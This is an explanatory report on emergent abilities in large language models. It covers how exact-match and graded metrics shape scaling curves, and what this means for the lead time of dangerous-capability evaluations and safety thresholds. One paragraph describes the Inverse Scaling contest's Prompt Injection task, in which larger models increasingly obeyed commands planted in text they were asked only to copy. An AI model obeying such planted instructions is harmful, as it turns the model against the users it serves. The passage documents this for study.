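# Emergent Abilities, Smooth Metrics and the Lead Time of AI Capability Evaluations

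## Lead time, emergence and how model ability is measured

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. Developers have improved these models largely by making them bigger and training them for longer. On most tests, scores rise gradually with size and training, but on some they stay near zero through many model sizes and then climb steeply. Researchers call the abilities behind these steep climbs emergent abilities. Since 2022 they have argued about whether the models change abruptly or the way tests are scored makes a gradual change look abrupt.

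The argument matters for safety because some abilities would be dangerous, such as breaking into well-defended computers or guiding a novice through the making of a biological weapon. Developers want stronger protections ready before a model can do such things, so they need advance warning. Lead time is the time between a reliable warning that an ability is coming and when a model has it.

### Training, compute and loss

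In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer breaks a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After enough rounds, the developer has a base model, which continues text well but does not reliably follow instructions.

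Post-training shapes how the model uses what it has learned. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning also produces reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains came mostly from larger pretraining runs, but recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used.

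Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, is the usual horizontal axis on charts of ability. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) attributes much of OpenAI's progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pretraining. The largest version of GPT-3 (2020) took about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). By 2025 the largest runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOPs, and compute for the biggest models had been growing about fivefold a year.

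Compute is still a loose guide to ability, because developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOPs each, including models that advanced the frontier. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported his disclosure in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of what a model has learned. For a single token the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, 0.7 for 0.5, and 4.6 for 0.01. The developer averages this over a body of text, usually text kept out of training, and a lower average is better. On held-out text, this average is also called log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's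 chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own figures and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99 on a set of OpenAI's internal source code. If the logarithm is natural, the model gave the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 37%.

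Loss has one great attraction for a forecaster, which is that it falls in a regular way. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss, or some other score, to model size, data or compute. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, use a simple version:

$$\text{loss}(N) = (N/c)^{\alpha}$$

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative constant. If α is −0.1, for example, every tenfold increase in parameters cuts the loss by about a fifth. Wei and colleagues cite fitted curves of this kind that hold across more than seven orders of magnitude.

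Loss is limited as a measure because it covers only pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, and notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Loss is also an average over all text, so it does not show which particular things a model can do.

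### From answers to scores

Researchers test a model's abilities on downstream tasks, which are tasks people care about for their own sake, such as arithmetic or coding. A benchmark is a fixed set of these tasks and a rule for scoring the answers. The scoring rule has a large effect on the shape of the curve when scores are plotted against model scale.

Many benchmarks use all-or-nothing rules. Exact match gives an answer 1 if it is identical to the target and 0 otherwise. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other option, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark score is the average over all questions. Under exact match, a model that answers 376 when asked to add 100 and 278 scores 0, the same as a model that answers −9.34 (example from Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*).

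Graded rules give credit for coming close. Token edit distance is the number of token changes needed to turn the answer into the target. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model assigned to the right answer. If a smaller model assigns the right answer a probability of 0.45 and a larger model assigns it 0.55, the Brier score improves modestly, from 0.30 to 0.20, while the multiple-choice grade goes from 0 to 1.

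Long answers stretch the difference further. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer has *n* tokens, the chance that the whole answer is right is about *pⁿ*. (Schaeffer and colleagues, who use this formula, concede that errors on different tokens are not really independent.) For an answer of ten tokens it gives these values:

| Chance that each token is right | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Exact match |
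|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A developer who watched only the exact-match column would see almost no improvement while the model went from five errors per answer to three, and then a steep rise. Early gains are even harder to detect on a small benchmark. With 100 questions, a model whose true exact-match rate is 0.1% will score zero about nine times in ten.

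Exact match can still be the right score. Jason Wei, whose paper collected the early reports of emergence, has argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters. The same is largely true of many dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a server, where nearly succeeding is still failing. An all-or-nothing score is often closer to measuring the ability people fear, but a graded score is more useful for tracking progress towards it, so a developer who wants warning has reason to keep both.

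Scores also depend on how testers prompt the model. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once researchers prompted them to work step by step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* contrasts this improvement with the gradual gains from making models larger. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. A low score after weak elicitation is poor evidence that the model lacks the ability.

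### Sharpness and unpredictability

Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They add that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their charts, performance stays near the level of guessing until models reach some critical scale, then rises well above that level. GPT-3 models, for example, began to solve three-digit sums when they reached 13 billion parameters.

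Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that this definition combines two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. An ability is sharp if it seems to appear almost at once as models grow, and unpredictable if nobody can tell in advance at what scale it will appear. The two properties often occur together, but neither implies the other.

The exact-match score in the table can jump sharply and still be predictable. To get half of all ten-token answers right, a model needs to get each token right about 93% of the time. If a researcher measures the per-token rate in a series of small models and finds that it rises along a steady curve, they can extend the curve to find the model size at which the rate will reach 93%, even while every existing model still scores close to zero on exact match.

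The opposite case, gradual change that takes people by surprise, is at least as important for safety. For example, an ability that no benchmark covers can improve in small steps for years without showing up in any test results. Wei and colleagues observe that developers do not explicitly train models on the tasks that later turn out to be emergent, and that the full range of tasks a model can perform is probably unknown.

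The other way is that people watch a smooth quantity without knowing what its values mean. When Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). Wei and colleagues had met the same difficulty. On six tasks with apparent jumps in scores, the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models that scored no better than chance, but the researchers could not tell from this improvement at what scale the scores would start to rise sharply.

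How sudden a change in ability looks also depends on how far apart the tested models are in training compute. Suppose an ability goes from negligible to reliable over a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months if compute grows fivefold a year. A developer who tests several models along the way will see gradual improvement, while one whose next model uses ten times the compute of the last will see a jump, even though the relation between compute and ability is the same.

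### Thresholds and warnings

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies and was published by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Most of the policies it covers set capability thresholds and compare them with test results. Google DeepMind (2024) calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It intends to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to have notice before a model reaches one of these levels. Each evaluation has an alert threshold, a result that indicates the model may be close to the critical level. The safety margin is the distance between the score that triggers action and the level judged dangerous.

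Developers test in advance because some of the necessary work is slow and some of the possible harm is irreversible. A model's weights (its parameters, stored as files) can be stolen as soon as training produces them, and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Security against theft therefore has to be in place by the time the model has the ability, which may be months before release. Before release, the developer also has to build safeguards against misuse, check that they withstand determined users, and arrange monitoring. The lead time is adequate if it is longer than these preparations take. If a model reaches the alert threshold before they are ready, the first version of Google DeepMind's framework provides for pausing further deployment or development, or for more precise tests.

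In 2026, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. By 18 August, it was rewriting that framework and adding monitoring that took about 20% extra compute (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold, which meant that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The model may have had this ability before OpenAI concluded that it did, in which case the true lead time was shorter than these dates suggest.

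A warning has to be based on a precursor, which is anything measurable that changes before the ability can be observed. The per-token success rate in the table is one precursor, and success at the separate steps of a long task may be another. A precursor gives lead time only if somebody measures it and has some idea of the value at which the ability appears. The warning must also be reliable. If an evaluator warned about every new model, the warnings would always be early, but developers would soon stop acting on them.

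### Three questions that people run together

Testing whether a model's ability jumps with size requires a measure that does not itself create jumps, and models close enough in size to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep but gradual rise. The evidence is contested. Alex Tamkin, then a researcher at Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that some discontinuities remain even on continuous measures and on single-step tasks.

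A chart is enough to show whether a score jumps. The score can jump while the ability improves steadily, as the table shows.

Whether anyone could have foreseen either one depends on the forecasters and the information they had at the time. A forecast made before the larger model existed, for a task named in advance, is good evidence. A smooth curve drawn afterwards is weaker evidence, because the person who drew it already knew which task to examine and which measure would give a smooth curve.

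Public discussion has often moved from whether jumps in measured ability depend on the metric to whether they can be predicted, which is a separate question. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer went from the finding that the jumps vanish under other metrics to a conclusion about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability: "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine that the Stanford work does not explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when, so that the abilities are in that sense "still unpredictable". Li's objection could hold even if Schaeffer is right about the scores.

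Lead time depends directly on foresight. People may have a year to prepare for an ability that appears abruptly if someone can calculate when it will appear, but they have no time to prepare for one that nobody has thought to measure, even if it develops gradually.

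## Benchmark records that showed abilities appearing abruptly

The first evidence that abilities could appear abruptly came from test scores that developers had already published. GPT-3's arithmetic results became the standard example. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes and tested each on three-digit addition. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

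### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic based an argument about safety on results like these. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* pointed out that a developer can calculate in advance roughly what loss a larger model will reach, but not what the model will be able to do. Loss is averaged over a large body of text, and any one task is a tiny part of it. Suppose three-digit sums account for one token in a million, and the loss on those tokens drops from 4 to 0. The model has learned to do these sums, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.000004. The paper compares this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on any given day.

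Their second example was DeepMind's Gopher models, tested on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The third example is weaker. Google's program-writing models improved very little over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled.

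A harmful ability might appear as abruptly as addition did. If small models lack it entirely, testing them gives no warning, and the developer first discovers it in the large model. Ganguli and colleagues add that predictable loss makes a bigger model a fairly safe investment, so companies will keep building bigger models without knowing which abilities they will have.

Ganguli and colleagues also looked at an ability that developers had little reason to test for. They asked models to predict which criminal defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a task they think language models should never do. Accuracy rose with size to 63% at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% achieved by the risk-scoring algorithm COMPAS. When the prompt included race, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.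 The bias grew smoothly with size, but Deep Ganguli told Quanta Magazine (*The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, 2023) that "you have to have a case in mind" to study such phenomena.

### The survey that named emergent abilities

Later in 2022, Wei and colleagues collected cases of this kind from earlier papers and gave them the name "emergent abilities". On their charts each point is one model, placed by its training compute and its score. Most of the tests used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples and the model gets no further training. These are four of their cases:

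| Test | Still near chance | Clearly above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | smaller GPT-3 and LaMDA models | GPT-3 at 2 × 10²² FLOPs, LaMDA at 10²³ |
| MMLU | GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla up to about 10²² | the same families at 3–5 × 10²³ |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) | every GPT-3 model, smaller Gopher models | Gopher at 5 × 10²³ |
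| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | GPT-3 and Chinchilla up to about 5 × 10²³ | PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

(LaMDA and PaLM are Google models, and Chinchilla is DeepMind's.)

The last column gives the scale at which a score first rises above the floor, which can be far short of competence. Wei and colleagues place the emergence of three-digit addition in GPT-3 at the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8% of sums right. The model that got 80% right used 14 times as much compute. In this case, anyone who took the 8% score seriously would have had some notice of the useful ability.

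Even experts who know a model well can misread a flat performance curve, as happened with the Word in Context benchmark. When GPT-3 failed the test, its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed a model that reads text in both directions. PaLM later passed with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute, so GPT-3 had failed for lack of scale.

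Some prompting and training techniques also helped only once models were large enough. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ training FLOPs. Fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks, but improved models of around 70 billion. An evaluator who tried these methods only on small models would have dismissed them and then underestimated the large models.

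### How common the jumps were

Any survey of striking cases leaves open how typical they are. The best evidence on that came from BIG-bench, the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark, for which 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks. Its organisers measured abruptness with a statistic they called breakthroughness. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formula. If *y₁*, *y₂* and so on are a task's scores in order of model size, then

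$$B = \frac{\pm\,(\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

with a plus sign if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. The top is the total change and the bottom is the size of a typical step. A companion statistic, linearity, uses the mean in place of the median. Take a task on which seven models score 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Its breakthroughness and linearity are both 6. If the scores are instead 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 60, breakthroughness rises to 60 and linearity drops to 2.7, because the median ignores the one large leap and the mean does not.

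About 5% of the tasks showed breakthroughs, according to Quanta Magazine. Wei and colleagues got a much higher figure when they sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand:

| Pattern as models grow | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 | 32% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| Other (noisy, unrelated to size, worse with size) | 40 | 19% |

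Part of the difference comes from PaLM, since 42 of the 67 tasks rose above near-random performance only with the PaLM models. Without those 42 tasks the share is 12%, still more than double the BIG-bench figure. The rest of the difference probably reflects the definition. Two of the co-authors judged by eye whether performance was "near-random", which they concede is subjective, and a task could qualify without a dramatic jump. Because the count depends on both the models and the definition, no single figure for how often abilities emerge deserves much weight.

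The 45 flat tasks matter more for forecasting. Wei and colleagues regard them as candidates for future emergence, but the scores did not show which would rise next. The type of task did not help much either. Analogical reasoning and word-sense tasks had some of the highest shares of emergent cases, while arithmetic, the source of the most famous example, had a fairly low share.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, took 56,143 BIG-bench records from 51 models, trained a small neural network on some of them and used it to predict scores they had held back. The network explained 94% of the variation in scores on emergent tasks and 95% on the others, and it did well on an arithmetic task with a famous jump. But they chose the held-back scores at random, so the training data usually included results on the same task from other models or with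 other numbers of worked examples. The network could therefore predict a jump already recorded elsewhere, whereas a developer training the first model to make the jump has no such record. When Ye and colleagues held back whole model families and whole tasks together, the figure for all tasks fell from 95% to 86%.

### Weak points in the charts

These charts establish that large models did things small ones could not. They are much poorer evidence that the change was sudden, even before one asks whether the scoring rule created the jump, as critics soon argued. The main trouble is the distance between models. These are the last two sizes in each of the main families:

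| Family | Second-largest (parameters) | Largest (parameters) | Increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 69 billion | 137 billion | 5× |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9× |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 175 billion | 14× |
| Gopher | 7 billion | 280 billion | 43× |
| Chinchilla | 7 billion | 70 billion | 66× |

At fivefold growth a year, the Gopher gap represents more than two years of progress, enough for steady improvement to look like a jump. Jason Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 51 MMLU subjects as emergent, and 44 of them first appear at the largest Chinchilla model, after the widest gap in the table. Breakthroughness also depends on the spacing between models. With only the first, fourth and last of the seven models above, the abrupt task would score 1.5 and the steady one 2.

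Some of the tests were very short. One emergent task, on logical arguments, had 32 questions. On a test of that length, a model with a true success rate of 25% would typically score about 8 points above or below that rate, so a modest rise could be luck, and random variation could hide a slow improvement.

Compute is also a poor scale for comparing models trained with different recipes. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, PaLM with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not, although PaLM had used less compute than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages, and from a different way of splitting numbers into tokens. They say that the scale at which an ability appears is not a fixed property of the ability. A model trained with a better recipe can therefore gain an ability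 while staying below a safety threshold set in FLOPs.

Each point on these curves usually comes from a single training run. Zhao and colleagues trained small models hundreds of times, changing only the random seed that sets the starting parameters and the order of the data. Performance rose smoothly with model size for some seeds and abruptly for others. Nobody can afford to repeat the largest runs this many times, so it is unclear how many of the jumps reported in 2022 would recur at the same model size.

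### Scores that fell before they rose

On some tasks, scores fell as models grew and then recovered, so the early trend pointed in the wrong direction. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. In one winner, Hindsight Neglect, the prompt contains ten examples of bets in which every good bet wins and every bad one loses. The model then has to judge a bet that had a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of winning $5, and that happened to win. Taking the bet was a mistake, but a model that has learned from the examples to treat winning bets as good ones will approve it. Every model series began near chance, then dropped below it at about 10²² FLOPs.

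Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, gave the 11 tasks to PaLM, whose largest version had used about five times the compute of any model in the contest. Only four tasks still got steadily worse. Six turned upwards at larger sizes, and one improved throughout. Accuracy on three of the tasks went as follows:

| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
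|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7% | 20.0% | 44.8% | 88.3% |
| Sig Figs (rounding to significant figures) | 40.8% | 37.8% | 26.8% | 59.9% |
| Redefine (using a symbol's new meaning) | 71.5% | 64.7% | 56.7% | 44.1% |

Over the first three sizes, Sig Figs and Redefine look alike. A forecaster who extended both trends would have been right about Redefine and badly wrong about Sig Figs. OpenAI's models made the same kind of turn on Hindsight Neglect, where accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, then reached 100% with GPT-4. (McKenzie and colleagues doubt whether GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors.)

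Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as noticing who won the bet. In their account, small models can do neither task and guess. Medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, so they confidently give wrong answers, while large models ignore it and do the intended task. If this is right, a falling score can be a sign of growing ability, but the score alone doesn't show whether or when it will recover. Scores also depend on the prompt. On a task about choosing useful new information, the largest PaLM model went from 36.7% to 83.4% when the prompt included one example with its reasoning written out.

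Performance can also start to fall as models scale up. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model must copy or capitalise sentences and ignore any commands inside them. In every model series, performance improved up to about 10²¹ FLOPs and then got worse, as models became good enough at following instructions to obey the planted ones. A developer who had tested only small models would have expected larger ones to resist these commands better.

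Larger models still sometimes do worse than smaller ones, but this is uncommon. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) compares vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with others in the same family. When one model was at least twice the size of the other, the larger did worse in 326 of 9,768 comparisons, or 3.3%. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that models of up to 10 billion parameters beat models of 70 billion or more on 115 of 1,485 problems.

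Some of the flat curves may be averages of opposite trends. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted MMLU questions by difficulty and scored 56 models by the probability each gave to the correct option. Performance on hard questions fell with scale and then rose, while performance on easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two patterns roughly cancelled out in the smaller models, so the average barely changed. It began to rise sharply at about the scale where performance on the easy questions started to recover.

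This suggests that splitting a test by difficulty and tracking each part could give warning while the overall score is still flat. Wu and Lo fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump. On three benchmarks, these curves predicted the later rise better than a standard curve fitted to overall accuracy. However, Wu and Lo had the benefit of hindsight, because they located each jump by eye on the full chart and chose the shapes of their curves to suit patterns they had already observed.

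## Re-scoring the same answers with smoother metrics

Nearly all the jumps on BIG-bench appeared under all-or-nothing scoring, and in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that this scoring produced the jumps. In their account, an ability that seems to appear suddenly across a family of models will seem to improve gradually when a researcher marks the same answers differently. If they are right, the small models were getting better all along, and a developer with a finer measure could have noticed.

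### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump

The argument starts from the loss on a single token, −ln *p*. A model with loss *L* gets that token right with probability

$$p = e^{-L}$$

If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance that an answer of *k* tokens scores as an exact match is

$$p^k = e^{-kL}$$

The number of wrong tokens is about *k*(1 − *p*), which changes in proportion to *p*. Schaeffer and colleagues suppose that *L* falls smoothly as a power of model size, and the rest follows from these formulas. Here is the result for an answer of ten tokens, assuming for illustration that loss falls as compute to the power −0.3:

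| Chance that each token is right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Exact match | Compute, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% | 1 |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 3% | 9 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% | 530 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% | 5,900 |

The models in the top two rows look almost equally incapable on a chart of exact match, although the second used nine times the compute of the first.

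Multiple-choice scores must jump for another reason, because the model only picks one option and doesn't have to get a chain of tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a hidden quantity rises smoothly with scale but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once the jumps get close to a metre.

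The exact-match formula explains the flat start of the published curves better than it explains the steep climb. Under the formula, −ln(score) equals *kL*, so for two scores on the same task, the ratio of their −ln(score) values is the ratio of the underlying losses, whatever the length of the answer. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% with 14 times the compute. Since −ln 0.08 is 2.5 and −ln 0.80 is 0.22, the formula implies that the loss on those digits fell about elevenfold. If loss had scaled as compute to the power −0.3, it would have fallen by a factor of only 2.2, and the score would have reached only 32%. The exponent that fits is about −0.9, so the model must also have been getting better at addition quickly.

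Part of that gap may come from how a model picks its tokens. The formula assumes that the model draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If it always outputs the likeliest token instead, it gets a digit right only when the correct digit is the likeliest one. This adds a threshold at every digit, which makes accuracy rise more steeply.

### What a larger test can detect

Schaeffer and colleagues also blame small tests. A test with 100 attempts can detect a success rate of about 1%, at which the model succeeds once on average and at least once in 63% of such tests. A test with 10,000 attempts can detect a rate of about 0.01%. In the formula, −ln 0.01 is 4.6 and −ln 0.0001 is 9.2, so the larger test detects the ability when the loss is still twice as high. If loss falls as compute to the power −0.3, halving it takes about ten times the compute. With compute growing fivefold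 a year, a hundredfold increase in attempts would therefore reveal the ability about 17 months earlier.

That figure depends heavily on the exponent. At −0.9, the value that fits GPT-3's addition scores, loss halves with 2.2 times the compute, and the extra notice shrinks to less than six months. More attempts also bring diminishing returns. At an exponent of −0.3, a hundredfold increase from 10,000 attempts to a million adds ten months of notice.

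A computer can easily generate extra arithmetic questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues added more, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance on exact match, including those that had seemed unable to do the sums. Where new questions are hard to produce, an evaluator can put the same question to the model many times. Hu, Liu and colleagues did this in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), using a method they call PassUntil. The model keeps producing answers until one or two pass, and the estimated success rate is the number of passes divided by the number of attempts. They stopped testing a question after about 100,000 attempts.

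Hu and colleagues tested models on Emoji Movie, a BIG-bench task in which the model names a film from a string of emojis, and a standard example of emergence. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates on the order of 1 in 100,000, and these rates rose steadily with size. Hu and colleagues also used such rates to forecast the scores of a larger model. Lucky guesses are a serious problem at rates this low, so they had to remove films whose titles are common words, such as *It*, which a model could produce without understanding the emojis.

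The method works poorly when guessing earns a score. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing gets 25%, and an evaluator needs about 7,500 questions to distinguish a true rate of 26% from chance with reasonable confidence. Repeated attempts also require a quick, reliable way to check each answer. Software can test 100,000 coding answers, but it isn't feasible for experts to mark 100,000 laboratory plans.

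### Arithmetic marked two ways

Schaeffer and colleagues' main experiment used the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. On sums whose answers had four or five digits, performance jumped with model size when scored by exact match, but improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by token edit distance.

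Four models are too few to establish smoothness, particularly when the largest is 26 times the size of the next. The way scores changed with answer length is better evidence. The formula implies that each extra digit should multiply exact match by a roughly constant factor and add a roughly constant amount to edit distance. Both quantitative predictions could have failed, but they held approximately. They also do not depend on how the models are spaced in size.

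Edit distance is still an odd way to mark arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives the sum 4,237 + 5,487 = 9,724. A model that answers 2,724 is wrong by 7,000, but edit distance counts only one wrong digit. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that the emergent abilities had "evaporated". The survey disputes this, arguing that the researchers had only changed the measure.

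A smooth graded score can also be useless as a precursor. Wu and Lo tried edit distance on a BIG-bench task in which the model unscrambles the letters of a word. Exact match showed the familiar late rise. Edit distance improved steadily among the smaller models and then went flat, and it correlated poorly with exact match. An evaluator watching edit distance would have seen progress stop before the ability appeared. Wu and Lo also tried a measure based on similarity of meaning, which correlated poorly with exact match too.

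In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Jason Wei objects to partial credit. He argues that any scheme for awarding it in arithmetic is arbitrary, and that researchers should measure what they want models to do, because they will optimise for whatever the benchmark rewards. This argument is especially strong for harmful capabilities. If an attack takes 50 steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from 8% to 61%. Skill at each step has improved only slightly, but the danger to the victim has risen sharply, whichever metric is used.

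A graded score could still give warning if it predicted the score people care about. Wei says that finding such a measure would be very significant, but that he had seen no substantial evidence of one for exact match or multiple choice. He says that OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that nobody could predict some behaviours even from models with half the compute. Schaeffer and colleagues chose edit distance after the jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic were already well known, and they reported no forecast for a future model.

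According to Barak, long chains of reasoning behave like the product in the formula, since one mistake can throw off everything after it. But forecasting with the formula is difficult because it requires identifying the component steps and measuring each one, and for many real tasks people may not know how to break the work down until they have seen it done.

### Which metrics show jumps on BIG-bench

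Outsiders could test GPT-3 but not PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that if jumps reflected real changes in a model, its score on a task that showed a jump should jump under every reasonable metric. They computed the breakthroughness statistic for each combination of task, metric and model family. Of the 39 metrics in use, at most five showed any sign of emergence. In Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent tasks, four metrics showed emergence, and two of them, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

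The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. If most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics, most emergent cases would appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores one task in several ways, and the other scores generally showed no emergence. They also used the probabilities LaMDA assigned to each option to compute Brier scores for tasks on which its multiple-choice grade had jumped, and the jumps disappeared.

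The paper also raises a statistical concern. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families, which makes about 88,000 combinations (the paper overestimates this at about a million). Anyone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will find some by chance. This is a good reason to distrust lists of striking examples, but it matters little for a jump that several model families share, such as the one on MMLU.

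### Jumps made to order in vision models

The remaining test ran the argument in reverse. Researchers had not reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer and colleagues set out to create some by changing only the score. They trained three kinds of network:

| Network and task | Smooth measure | Measure that produced a jump |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders that compress and rebuild small photographs | Average squared error | Share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff |
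| Convolutional networks that read handwritten digits | Share of digits read correctly | Share of sets of digits read without a single mistake |
| Transformers that classify handwritten characters | Share of characters classified correctly | Share of sequences classified without a single mistake |

Each time, the new measure gave a curve much like the published ones for language models. A digit-reading network that reads 80% of digits correctly gets all ten digits in a set right only 11% of the time, because of the product rule.

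These experiments prove that a metric can produce an apparent jump when performance is improving smoothly, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language model. The paper states that language models may well have emergent abilities, and claims only that some previously reported ones appear to be artefacts of the analysis. Schaeffer went further in public, telling Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

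### Jumps that survive graded scores

Wei and colleagues had tested partial-credit metrics before Schaeffer's paper appeared. For three BIG-bench tasks in which the model writes out its answer, they plotted every available metric, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which give credit for answers that resemble the target. The jump remained under all of them, so they concluded that exact match could not fully explain it.

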